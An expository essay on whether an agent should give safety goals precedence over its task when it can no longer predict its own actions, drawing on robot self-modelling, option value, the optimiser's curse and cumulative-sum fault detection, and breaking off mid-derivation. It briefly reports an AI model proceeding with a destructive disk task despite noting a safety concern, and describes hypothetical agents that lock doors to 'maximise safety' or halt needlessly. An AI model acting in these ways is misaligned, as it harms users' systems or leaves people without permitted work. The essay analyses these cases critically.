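# How an agent should rank task and safety goals when it can no longer predict its own actions

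## What it means for an agent to lose track of its own actions

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot, or a program that operates a computer. To choose between actions, it needs to predict what each one will do. A driver expects the car to slow down when she presses the brake pedal, and a robot's planning software stores an estimate of how far the robot will roll after a braking command. These predictions are usually good enough, but brakes wear and software changes, and an agent can end up issuing commands whose results it no longer predicts well. It must then decide whether to carry on with its task, proceed more carefully, stop, or hand over to someone else. That decision depends on how it ranks finishing the task against avoiding harm, and on whether that ranking should change once its predictions become unreliable.

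An agent's *self-model* is whatever it uses to predict the effects of its own actions, including whether it can carry them out. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes self-modelling as learning a predictive model of one's own dynamics, which lets the agent try out behaviours internally, without physical trials. Within the self-model, the *forward model* takes the current state $s$ and a command $a$ and predicts the next state, $\hat{s}' = f(s, a)$. The *prediction error* is the actual next state minus the predicted one, $s' - \hat{s}'$.

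Some prediction error is normal. A robot's self-model never captures every detail of slippage, friction and fast movement, as *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) notes of the models its robot used. If a robot takes longer than predicted to stop once, on a dusty patch of floor, that error is noise. A *self-model failure* is a lasting loss of accuracy in an agent's predictions about its own actions.

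The agent's *task goal* is what someone set it to achieve, such as delivering a parcel. A *safety goal* limits the harm it may cause while doing so. Engineers often write safety goals as prohibitions. The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (a method for working out how a control system could cause harm), gives the example of an aircraft's automatic brake controller, which must not command braking during a normal takeoff. When the two goals conflict, a rule has to set their *precedence*, meaning which one takes priority.

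### Four failures that can look alike

A robot may roll past its stopping point because its command no longer has the same effect, for example after a brake has worn or a joint has drifted out of calibration. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced a walking robot's right hind leg with a damaged one and kept steering it with the self-model of the intact body. The same commands no longer produced the same movement.

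An agent may also attempt something it cannot do because its self-model lists an ability, such as lifting a certain crate or writing to a certain disk, that it lacks or has lost. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, includes a task that asks for a 20,000 GB swap partition on a 54 GB disk. Claude Sonnet 4 noted a safety concern but proceeded, citing the user's request. This is only partly a case of overestimated ability, since the agent had noticed a reason to hold back.

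The outside world can also change, as when someone moves a shelf or wets the floor. For software, *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes how documentation goes stale and undocumented behaviour accumulates until the agent's internal model no longer matches its surroundings, without any signal of the mismatch.

The remaining possibility is that the robot stopped where it should have and the sensor is wrong. The best-known accident of this type is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) traces step by step. The legs deployed during the descent, as planned. Sensors in the footpads picked up the vibration and sent a momentary signal to the computer, which shut down the descent engines. The lander fell freely and hit the surface at about 80 km/h. On Thomas's account, every component met its specification. The engines shut down as commanded,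 and a forward model of them would have predicted the fall correctly, but the computer's estimate of the lander's position was wrong.

An agent cannot tell which of these has happened from a single prediction error without further evidence or assumptions. The robot that overshoots might record the same number whether the cause is a worn brake, a wet floor or a faulty distance sensor. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021), a robot arm uses a three-dimensional view of its own body to work out the joint angles that would have produced that view, then compares them with the angles it commanded. This distinguishes a broken motor from a change in body shape, but the method assumes that these are the only two possibilities and that the view is accurate.

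### Why a worn brake is not like a moved shelf

Every plan, including a plan to stay safe, relies on the agent's own actions, so an agent that can't predict them can't be sure of making itself safe. If someone has moved a shelf, a robot's map is out of date, but the robot can still brake, back away and look again, and it has no new reason to doubt those actions. If its brake is worn, it can't rely on a plan to "stop before the crossing" or "approach slowly", because both depend on braking. An agent that misjudges its own abilities has the same problem, because its plan to call for help assumes that it can call for help.

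Experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues show this dependence. They trained simulated robots to walk and jump inside the self-model. Given a starting state and the agent's first action, the self-model predicted the next state, which the agent used to choose its second action, and this repeated until the episode ended. The method worked well when the self-model was good, and a policy trained this way also made a real robot with twelve joints walk. If the self-model were bad, each step's error would feed into the next, and nothing inside the loop would reveal it.

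*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the physical world, argues that when an agent uses the same faulty representation to propose a trajectory and to judge its safety, the judgement gives little protection. It recommends that self-checks use evidence independent of whatever generated the action.

The difference between an agent that distrusts its sensors and one that distrusts its own actions is a matter of degree. A bad sensor can also spoil every plan, since planning starts from an estimate of the current state, and the Mars Polar Lander had no harmless command to fall back on. But an agent that distrusts its sensors can often still stop without them, whereas one that distrusts its brake cannot rely on being able to stop. Self-model failures are also usually partial. A worn brake, for example, does not affect the radio or the gripper. *Physical AI* therefore recommends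 restricting the actions that depend on the affected component. In its example, an inspection robot with unreliable positioning keeps taking local measurements but no longer drives itself near hazardous equipment. This is an example of a *fallback*, the behaviour an agent adopts when it stops pursuing its task in the normal way.

### The sense of control

To notice any of this while acting, an agent needs a *sense of control*, which is a running estimate of how well its actions are producing the results it intends. People have a corresponding feeling, and later modellers have adopted the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie's account of where it comes from.

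*The Sense of Control and the Sense of Agency* (Pacherie, 2007) describes two internal models. An inverse model works out the command that should bring about a desired outcome, and a forward model predicts the consequences of that command. Comparing predicted with actual consequences allows a person to correct the movement. Pacherie proposes that these comparisons take place at three levels, which *The phenomenology of action* (2008) names after distal, proximal and motor intentions. Getting a drink of water is a distal intention, reaching for this glass now is a proximal one, and the exact path of the arm belongs to the motor level. In this account, how far someone feels in control is the weighted result of the comparisons at all three levels. The results can differ between levels, as when a person drives flawlessly to the wrong address.

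A person who detects a mismatch at the motor level knows only that something is wrong, while at the higher levels she may know what. She does not notice ordinary motor corrections. When these are not enough, control passes to the proximal level, where she compensates consciously. If that fails too, control passes to the distal level, where she revises the plan. Pacherie gives the example of a driver who brakes behind a slowing truck and gets no response from the car. She had been braking more or less automatically, and now she is suddenly aware of what she was trying to do.

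Pacherie draws support from experiments by Marc Jeannerod and co-workers in which people drew lines towards a target with a stylus. They could not see their hand, and the computer bent the line on the screen further to one side from trial to trial. They corrected for small biases without knowing it, but beyond about 14 degrees on average they changed strategy and began to monitor the hand deliberately. Jeannerod's group took this as the point where people notice that what they see and what they feel disagree. Pacherie prefers to say that they notice a gap between what they predicted they would see and what they saw, and she cites another experiment, in which vibrating a tendon gave people a false sense of where their arm was. They moved the arm correctly, opposite to the direction they had said they would need, but 60 to 70 per cent of them afterwards drew the movement they had planned instead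 of the one they had made. So people can miss a very large discrepancy between planned and actual movement when no visual feedback exposes it.

A sense of control depends on having a reliable internal model and getting results that fit it, not on success alone. Pacherie observes that a novice tennis player whose shot lands where she wanted still feels little control, because she has not yet learned what her strokes do. The idea is useful for artificial agents because a robot with a worn brake can stop in the right place several times by luck, without being able to predict where it will stop.

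Haggard (2026) raises two objections to the comparison account in *Sense of Agency*, an encyclopedia article on the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. The first is that a perfect match produces a prediction error of zero, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience. This objection is about feelings, so it need not trouble someone who only wants a robot to keep an estimate. The second, which applies to robots too, is that people also infer afterwards, from the outcome, that they must have caused something, so part of the sense of agency is reconstruction. An agent that builds its estimate this way could credit itself with results it did not bring about.

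Pacherie distinguishes tracking control, which keeps an action on course, from collateral control, which checks for undesirable side effects and can lead a person to change or even abort the action. Collateral control comes close to a safety goal, but Pacherie is describing what people do. She gives no rule that collateral control should take precedence over tracking control once the sense of control drops.

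### How the question arose

According to Haggard, the idea that a command can be used to predict its own consequences goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century. Helmholtz wanted to know why the world seems to stand still when the eyes move. He argued that the brain uses the command to the eye muscles to predict how the image will shift, then subtracts the predicted shift before the image reaches awareness. Psychologists later used the same comparison between predicted and actual results to explain why some patients experience their own movements as somebody else's.

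Roboticists encountered this problem in damaged robots. In the 2000s Josh Bongard and colleagues built a four-legged robot that worked out a model of its own body and used it to walk. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* describes the method as keeping a population of candidate self-models, starting with the undamaged body, and computing what each one predicts for each possible action. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modelling with control adaptation, in which the robot searches directly for behaviour that works and does not model its own body. Such a robot has no explicit forward model to consult, so it would have to judge how well it controls itself by the results of its actions. Both lines of work aim to get the robot moving again. Whether it should pursue its task in the meantime is a separate question.

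Cognitive modellers have built a sense of control into artificial agents. In *Towards autonomous artificial agents with an active self*, Kahl, Wiese and colleagues (2021) begin with an inline skater on rough ground, who compensates for the bumps as long as she can and slows down or starts walking when she can no longer keep stable control. They argue that robots need a comparable way to assess what they can bring about, and they build a simulated agent with a sensorimotor and a cognitive layer of control to provide it. In *Hierarchies of Action Control*, Heinrich (2026) had people rate their control after every trial of a continuous task. The ratings combined prior expectations with observed performance, and people differed widely in how much weight they gave performance. He takes the sense of control to reflect how accurately internal forward models predict, and writes that current artificial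 agents typically have no explicit representation of their own control capabilities.

Safety engineers treat the same problem as a question about design. The *STPA Handbook* has analysts ask why a controller might issue an unsafe command and, separately, why equipment might fail to carry out a command properly. A diagram in Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* places possible faults around the control loop, at the actuator, the sensor, outside disturbances and the controller's "process model", its picture of the thing it controls. These positions roughly match the four failures above, since overestimated ability is one way for the process model to be wrong. Designers use the analysis to decide which behaviour to rule out before anyone builds the system, but it does not by itself give a running controller a way to reorder its goals.

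Little published work directly tests whether an agent gives safety goals precedence when its self-model becomes unreliable, or whether doing so improves its behaviour. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) comes close. It makes software agents' tools misbehave and scores the response, with 35 per cent of the marks for acknowledging the failure, 30 for not fabricating results, 20 for retrying within bounds or deferring safely, and 15 for taking no unsafe action afterwards. But an agent could earn full marks without ever changing its priorities. Much of the case for or against safety-first reordering therefore has to come from related evidence and from argument.

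### An invented warehouse robot

Arguments of this sort are easier to check with numbers. The following robot is invented, and its figures come from no real machine.

The robot carries goods around a warehouse and brakes once before each delivery, which gives it one reading of its stopping distance. A sound brake stops it in 0.50 m on average and a worn one in 0.60 m. The standard deviation is 0.05 m in both cases, so some stops could easily come from either brake. The robot scales all readings to one speed so that it can compare them. Before any reading, there is a 1 per cent chance that the brake is worn.

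A delivery is worth 10 units and a collision is worth −10,000. After each reading, the robot can deliver at full speed, deliver slowly, or stop and forfeit the delivery.

| | Full speed | Slow | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the task (units) | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of collision per delivery, worn brake | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Chance of collision per delivery, sound brake | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are simplifications. A robot with a sound brake can still hit something, and the zero for a stopped robot with a worn brake holds only because the robot is already at rest and stays there. That zero would not be guaranteed if the robot first had to brake in traffic.

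## Reasons for putting safety goals first, and objections to them

The most familiar argument for putting safety goals first is that a safety failure can be much worse than a task failure. For the warehouse robot, a collision is a thousand times as bad as a forfeited delivery. Three other arguments start from what happens to an agent's predictions when its self-model fails.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

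An agent should hold off on an action and check whether its self-model is sound if the action would do far more harm if the model is wrong than good if it is right, and nobody could reverse the harm. This assumes that the agent can check the model in the meantime and still act later.

An action might gain 10 units if the agent's self-model is right and lose 1,000 if it is wrong. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the self-model is wrong, acting now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, while never acting has a value of 0. If a perfect test of the self-model uses up 1 unit, testing first and acting only after a pass has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

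Economists first made this argument about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, considered developments that cannot later be reversed. Anthony Fisher restated the model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A decision maker can develop a tract of land now or wait, and after one period she learns what each choice is worth. Let $B_1$ be the later benefit of developing and $B_0$ the later benefit of preserving. The *option value* of waiting is

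$$E[\max(B_0, B_1)] - \max(E[B_0], E[B_1]).$$

The first term is the expected benefit for someone who learns the truth before choosing, and the second is the expected benefit for someone who has to choose based on averages. In the example, $B_1$ is either 10 or −1,000 and $B_0$ is 0, so the first term is 9.5 and the second is 0. The option value is the difference, 9.5, which is the most the agent should give up for a perfect test. Fisher shows that option value is never negative and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. He adds that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had just used the averages.

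How much caution this argument supports depends on how likely the failure is. Without a test, acting is better than abstaining once the chance of a faulty self-model falls below about 1 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, acting has an expected value of 4.95, but testing first has an expected value of 8.95. Below 0.1 per cent, testing lowers the expected value, so the agent should act without it.

The test also has to catch most faults. At 5 per cent doubt, testing and then acting is worth 8.5 − 50$m$, where $m$ is the share of faulty self-models the test misses, so a test that misses more than 17 per cent of them is worse than doing nothing. This is a problem for an agent that can no longer predict its own actions, because the test is usually one of those actions. A robot that tries its brake in a busy aisle could cause the collision the test was meant to prevent.

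*SafeCommit* (2026), a method for agents that act on stored memories, turns the argument into a procedure. The controller keeps a set of possibilities that its history has not ruled out, and commits to an action only if it is safe under all of them. If no action qualifies, the controller runs the most useful probe and checks again. If no probe is expected to help enough, it defers, escalates to someone else or abstains. The procedure protects the agent only against possibilities in the set, so a type of brake fault that nobody included could still lead to an unsafe action.

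The most serious objection comes from Fisher's own analysis. Postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting. If the warehouse robot stays parked, it gets no more readings of its brake, so waiting has no option value unless a technician inspects the brake. Staying parked may still be right, as in the example at 5 per cent doubt, but only because the possible loss from moving outweighs the possible gain.

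Waiting can also close off options. According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the argument requires all three of uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, and the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. A robot delivering a vaccine that must stay cold, for example, may not be able to deliver it tomorrow. Treating the choice as either acting or waiting is also a simplification. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the model's conclusions need changing when a decision maker can develop land to any degree instead of fully or not at all. The warehouse robot can likewise take a middle course by delivering slowly.

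### The optimiser's curse

Most planning agents choose the action with the best predicted result. An action can rank first because it is good or because the agent has overestimated its result, so the chosen action tends to turn out worse than predicted. When the agent can no longer predict its own actions, its prediction errors grow, and so does this bias. The agent should therefore be suspicious when a plan looks good enough to justify relaxing a safety goal.

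Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the disappointment occurs even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average before the agent selects the highest. With ten equally good actions and independent, normally distributed errors, the agent overrates the action it picks by about 1.54 standard deviations on average. The figure is 0.85 with three actions and about two with thirty, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay by the blogger lukeprog. Suppose the warehouse robot has ten routes worth 10 units each, and its prediction errors have a standard deviation of 4 units. On average, it will expect about 16 units from the route it picks and get 10.

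In that case the mistake is harmless, because all the routes were equally good. The curse also weakens as the options' true values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) give an example with three options, where the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. These figures correct their earlier ones of 0.22 and 0.05, so the effect persists at wider gaps than they first reported.

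More harm comes from comparing good predictions with bad ones. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal points out that an option can look best just because its estimate is more uncertain. A commenter on lukeprog's essay gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box is correctly labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but rolls of twenty-sided dice have scrambled their labels, which range from 36 to 60. Anyone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50. For a robot with a worn brake, every plan that involves braking is like a box with a scrambled label, and a plan that avoids braking is like the box marked 50.

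Planners that search through a *world model*, a learned forward model of the agent and its surroundings, compare far more than ten options. A common one samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples again around those, and repeats this 30 times. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran such a planner on simulated tasks and carried out its current plan after every round. On a task that involved getting through a door between two rooms, plans succeeded 56 per cent of the time after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, even though the model's predicted results kept improving. Tian and colleagues tried thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent.

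On the room task, the model's predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones about as well as a coin toss. Limiting commands to the range seen in training helped on that task but not on a task where a robot arm moved a cube, because the planner had combined commands within that range into sequences whose results the model mispredicted.

This happens partly because planners can propose actions unlike any in the training data, as *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains. The model then has to predict states that it has rarely or never seen. Being accurate on average does not make a model safe either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) observes that even a strong model may overestimate a few cases, and that an optimiser will systematically pick those. These experiments used models of undamaged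 systems. After a self-model failure, even familiar commands have unfamiliar results, so the problem would probably get worse, though none of these studies tested that.

Bad plans can have causes other than the curse. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that search can fail even with a perfect forward model, because good action sequences become extremely rare as plans get longer.

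Errors that affect all plans alike also do little to change which one the planner chooses. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, separate the error that all candidate plans share from the part that can reorder them. In one case, further training cut prediction error by 23 per cent without improving the planner's choices. If a worn brake adds 0.10 m to the stopping distance on every route, the robot will probably still choose the right route. But staying still doesn't involve the brake, so an error shared by all the moving plans can make the robot move when it should have stayed still, even though it ranks the routes correctly.

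The standard remedy is to discount high estimates before choosing. Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. If the true values of routes vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the robot's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 4, only a fifth of the variance in its predictions comes from real differences between routes. The robot should therefore revise a prediction of 16 down to 11.2.

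This remedy is also the main objection to using the curse as an argument for ranking safety first, because an agent that discounts its predictions correctly has already dealt with the problem and doesn't need to reorder its goals. But the agent has to know how large its errors are, and readers of lukeprog's essay objected that it is unclear where a suitable prior should come from. This is even harder for an agent whose self-model has just failed, since its recorded errors are for the old brake. The curse therefore supports putting safety first only to the extent that the agent cannot tell how much to discount.

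### Safe actions that need less accurate predictions

Some safe actions turn out well under a wide range of self-models, while finishing the task often requires an accurate one. An agent whose self-model has failed may therefore still be able to meet its safety goals when it can no longer rely on finishing its task, so it makes sense to put those goals first.

Suppose a warehouse robot makes a successful delivery only if it stops within 0.10 m of a mark, and it starts braking where a sound brake would stop it on the mark. It succeeds about 95 per cent of the time with a sound brake and about half the time with a worn one. Now suppose a pallet is 1 m ahead and the robot brakes at once. Even with a worn brake, the pallet is eight standard deviations beyond the usual stopping point, so the robot doesn't need to know which brake it has in order to stop before the pallet.

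The objection is that many safe actions are not like this. If a forklift is approaching, the robot has to get out of the way, and to do that it needs the same self-model that has failed. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, describes a planner that predicts the robot's next state at each step, with a safety constraint on how fast the robot's predicted distance from the nearest hazard may shrink. Younger writes that the planner "enforces safety in the learned model rather than in the environment". If the robot's motors no longer respond as the model predicts, a plan can satisfy the constraint at every step and still take the robot into the hazard. *Physical AI* attaches a similar condition to its planning rule, which caps the probability of breaking any safety constraint but is only as good as the agent's predictions.

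Backup manoeuvres have the same weakness. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that engineers verify such manoeuvres only for particular starting states and dynamics. A delayed command or a weakened motor can carry the robot out of those states before the manoeuvre begins, and a correct alarm can come too late. Some safe actions are also harder than the task itself. For example, a pilot with a damaged rudder will probably find it easier to keep flying level than to land.

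So this argument favours actions that don't depend on the part that has failed, not safety goals as such, and an agent has to check that such an action is available. Some accidents happened because a fallback needed abilities the system had already lost.

### When the estimate of risk is itself suspect

To weigh a task against a risk, an agent needs to estimate the probability of harm. It usually bases this estimate on its self-model, so when the self-model fails, the estimate becomes unreliable too. A fixed rule that doesn't depend on the estimate, such as "if in doubt, stop", may then work better than a new calculation.

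In the earlier example, an agent that puts the chance of a faulty self-model at 0.5 per cent will act, because it expects to gain 4.95 units. If the true chance is 5 per cent, acting has an expected value of −40.5 units, while stopping, as the fixed rule requires, yields 0. But if the true chance is 0.1 per cent, stopping gives up an expected gain of 8.99 units. If these are the only two possibilities, the fixed rule does better on average when the true chance is 5 per cent in more than about 18 per cent of cases.

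There is evidence that an agent's uncertainty can be a poor guide to danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) examined a simulated agent that detects obstacles up to 5 m away with lidar, a laser distance sensor. The forward model's uncertainty was highest in open space, where it had little data, and low for obstacles it had already detected and tracked. Collisions happen near obstacles, so an agent that took more care when uncertain would have been most careful where it was safest. Wang and colleagues add that a model whose confidence is accurate on average may still be overconfident about the plans the agent carries out, because planning selects the predictions that look best.

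A defender of calculation could reply that if the agent thinks its estimate of 0.5 per cent might be too low, it should raise the figure and calculate again. In the example, an agent that knew its estimates were too low in 18 per cent of cases would arrive at a chance of about 1 per cent, the point at which acting stops being worthwhile even without the fixed rule. The fixed rule is therefore better only if the agent cannot make this correction, for instance because it has never experienced a failure of this kind and has no record of how far off its estimates are.

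The agent might also find a better source for the number. *Learning from World Feedback* compared the model's uncertainty with signals from the lidar, which rose at boundaries, and with a separately trained collision predictor, which rose just before contact. An agent with such a signal needs a fixed rule less, provided the signal doesn't depend on whatever has failed.

Another objection is that putting safety first doesn't determine which action is safe. If a robot is rolling towards a crossing and cannot tell whether to brake or steer, the ranking doesn't help it choose, and comparing the two options would rely on the same predictions it can no longer trust. The usual answer is that designers should make this judgement in advance, when they can test the machine and have time to think. This replaces the agent's faulty knowledge with the designers' incomplete knowledge, which is often an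 improvement, but the agent must still recognise when it is in a situation they planned for.

### When holding back does harm

All four arguments are harder to accept when doing nothing causes harm, as it often does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The ways it lists of losing control include giving up at the first failed goal, decision paralysis, and replacing productive goals with unproductive ones. The paper is mainly about people and humanity as a whole, but its definition covers any actor that can set goals. By that definition, a robot that parks itself after every surprising prediction error has lost control of its work, even if it has few collisions.

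They also observe that an actor can lose control at one level and keep it at another. For example, a warehouse that gives up one delivery to keep its aisles open loses little. *Physical AI* similarly supports restraint, arguing that an agent that declines to intervene because it has too little evidence may be acting appropriately. Whether holding back is a failure depends on what the agent knew and on the consequences of its inaction.

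An ambulance is the hardest case, because its task is to protect someone. Suppose a self-driving ambulance has the same 5 per cent chance of a faulty self-model, with the same gain and loss from driving on, but stopping now is worth −60 because the patient may die. Driving on is still worth −40.5, so it is better than stopping. Running a quick, perfect test first is better than either, even if testing loses 1 unit. The ambulance drives if it passes and stops if it fails, which is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 − 1 = 5.5. If there is no time for a test, a strict safety-first ranking makes the ambulance stop, which is the worst of the three options.

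If the patient's death also counts as a harm caused by the ambulance, the safety goal forbids stopping as well. Both courses then break the safety goal, and ranking safety first no longer determines which to choose. Either the designers have to compare the two harms beforehand, or the agent has to do it at the time. Putting safety first is most useful for tasks like delivering parcels, where failure matters little and hurts nobody.

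### Limiting one's own harm and maximising safety

Putting safety first can mean giving priority to a safety limit or to a goal of maximising safety. The limit might be that a warehouse robot must not hit anyone, which the robot can usually satisfy by staying where it is. A robot with the goal of maximising safety would try to bring about as few injuries as possible, by any means. It might park across the main aisle to stop all forklifts from moving, or lock the doors to keep people out.

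A maximiser also has to deal with hazards it didn't create. *Physical AI* warns that an agent may damage nearby equipment when it removes an obstruction, and may endanger itself or others when it approaches malfunctioning machinery. Both risks are greater for a robot that can't predict its own actions.

The optimiser's curse makes matters worse, because an agent that searches for the safest-looking action will tend to find one whose safety it has overpredicted. Younger writes that optimisers seek out inputs where a learned model has hallucinated large returns or complete safety. A limit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Some actions will appear to respect the limit only because of a prediction error, and an agent that picks the most rewarding action that appears to respect it may well pick one of these. That is a reason to leave a margin, or to require safety under every remaining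 possibility, as *SafeCommit* does.

The limit has a real drawback, because it gives the robot no reason to help. A robot that only has to avoid causing harm can see a fire start and do nothing. Designers can partly solve this by adding a separate duty to raise the alarm. This duty doesn't require driving or braking, and it is much narrower than an instruction to make the warehouse as safe as possible.

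### How long safety should come first

The option-value argument applies only while the agent can still learn whether its self-model is sound. Once a test has shown this, the agent has no more reason to wait and should act or abstain according to the result. If it can't learn anything further, only the size of the possible loss counts.

Designers can reduce the optimiser's curse, which lasts as long as the agent's prediction errors are large and hard to gauge. Lu and colleagues had a planner score its options with three separately trained models and penalise disagreement between them. On one task this raised the success rate from 89.6 to 92.0 per cent, whereas giving a single model three times as many samples didn't help. The three models still shared some errors, and if they all represented the robot as it was before its brake wore out, averaging them wouldn't reveal the wear.

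If safety goals come first because safe actions are less demanding, that priority can be relaxed in stages. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes safety filters that block commands that could lead to failure or that take the agent where its forward model is uncertain. As the agent collects data, the region it can predict grows and the filter blocks less. A robot that relearns its stopping distance at low speed could resume slow deliveries first and fast ones later.

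Because risk estimates are unreliable, the ranking should arguably be closer to a fixed rule. An agent that can't trust its estimate of the danger also can't trust its own finding that the danger has passed, so it should not lift the restriction based on that finding alone. A technician, or a sensor that doesn't depend on the failed part, could lift it instead. The ranking would then be temporary, but the agent's own calculations couldn't change it.

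None of the four arguments supports an absolute ranking, in which safety comes before the task whatever the probabilities. Raising the possible loss from 1,000 to 10,000 units lowers the level of doubt at which the agent should stop from about 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, but for any finite loss, acting is still worthwhile if the doubt is small enough. Treating the loss as infinite would rule out every action with any chance of causing it, which for a robot in a busy aisle could include standing still. An absolute ranking needs a different kind of reason, such as a moral rule that forbids certain harms whatever the benefit.

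## Detecting that predictions about one's own actions have failed

An agent must notice that its self-model has failed before it can respond. To do so, it has to record what it expected an action to do, compare that with what happened, and judge whether its errors have become larger or more persistent than usual. The warehouse robot has only a handful of stopping distances to judge from, and a working brake could have produced any one of them.

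### Recording the prediction and measuring the result

The robot should store its prediction before it acts. If it reconstructs the prediction afterwards, it may use a self-model already adjusted to the new reading, which would make the error look too small. It should also record which stage of the task it had reached. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot tightening a cap, where resistance is normal at the end but may indicate a fault before the threads engage.

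The agent has to measure whether its action worked, because an acknowledged command does not show that. If a robot arm's joints move normally during a transfer of material but the reading on the balance stays the same, the transfer may have been empty, which the joint sensors alone would not reveal. A program can get a success message for a file that never reached the disk, so it should read the file back. Timing matters too, because a measurement taken after a robot has pulled its arm away may reveal little about the contact that failed.

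The robot then divides the error by its usual spread. A sound brake stops it in 0.50 m on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, so a stop of $x$ metres has a scaled error of $z = (x - 0.50)/0.05$. For a stop of 0.60 m, $z$ is 2. Scaling makes errors in metres, degrees and seconds comparable, but it doesn't always improve detection. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) compared several monitors on short recordings from a simulated pushing task, 700 of them normal and 5,250 artificially disturbed. When one recording of each kind was compared, the disturbed one had the higher plain prediction error 98.2 per cent of the time and the higher scaled error 97.2 per cent of the time. The difference is small and comes from a single task.

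### One large error or many small ones

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever an error exceeds three standard deviations in either direction. If a sound brake's errors follow a normal distribution, this produces a false alarm about once in 370 stops, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control. A worn brake lengthens the robot's average stop by two standard deviations. The test takes an average of 6.3 stops to detect that shift, and 44 to detect a shift of one standard deviation. It is slow because it judges each stop separately, so a run of slightly long stops doesn't raise an alarm, however long the run is.

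A *cumulative-sum test*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds these small errors up. After each stop, the robot updates a running total,

$$C_i = \max(0,\; C_{i-1} + z_i - k), \qquad C_0 = 0,$$

and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting $k$ pulls the total down as long as the brake is sound. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long run of good stops doesn't build up a credit that would hide later bad ones. A second total does the same for stops that are too short.

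With both totals running and the common setting of $k = 1/2$ and $h = 5$, the test raises a false alarm once every 465 stops on average. It detects a shift of one standard deviation after an average of 10.4 stops and a shift of two after 4.0. It detects a worn brake sooner than the single-error test and raises fewer false alarms. If the robot makes four stops of 0.60 m in a row, each adds 1.5 to the total, which passes the limit on the fourth stop. The single-error test would never raise an alarm for such stops, however many there were, because none is more than two standard deviations from the average.

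Bourazas (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Statistical Process Control* that the best value of $k$ is half the shift the agent wants to detect. For the worn brake, that is $k = 1$. Suppose the robot watches only for long stops and accepts a false alarm every 500 stops. An approximation in the notes then gives an average delay of about 3.0 stops with $k = 1$ and 3.5 with $k = 1/2$. The gain is modest, and the designers can get it only if they know beforehand how much wear lengthens a stop.

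The single-error test detects a shift of three standard deviations faster than the cumulative sum does, in 2.0 stops rather than 2.6, so engineers often run both tests together. After a repair that may not have worked, they can also make the cumulative sum more sensitive by starting it at half the limit instead of at zero. This cuts the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms shrinks only from 465 to 430. The last time the sum was zero before an alarm is an estimate of when the fault began, and so helps identify which earlier results the agent should distrust.

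These figures assume that errors are independent. If the robot makes several stops in the same dusty aisle, they will probably all be a little long. Bourazas gives an example in which each error includes half of the previous one, and the average interval between false alarms falls from 200 observations to 38. The usual remedy is to model the pattern in the normal errors and apply the test to what remains. The test can also react to a brake that has become erratic without becoming weaker. In another of Bourazas's examples, where the errors are independent, doubling the standard deviation without changing the average triggers an alarm after about 15 observations.

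All of these tests can miss gradual wear if the robot keeps updating its expected stopping distance, because each slightly longer stop raises the distance it expects. One precaution is to compare results with a model that doesn't change. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of learned forward models, describes a system called Check-VLA that checks a robot's actions against a separately trained model whose parameters stay fixed during the check.

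### From errors to a probability of failure

To weigh a delivery against a possible collision, the robot needs a probability that its brake is worn, and an alarm alone doesn't provide one. Bayes' rule does. The robot starts with the odds of wear and multiplies them, after each stop, by how much more likely that stopping distance is with a worn brake than with a sound one. For this robot, the ratio is

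$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{worn})}{p(x \mid \text{sound})} = \exp\!\left(\frac{0.60 - 0.50}{0.05^2}\,(x - 0.55)\right).$$

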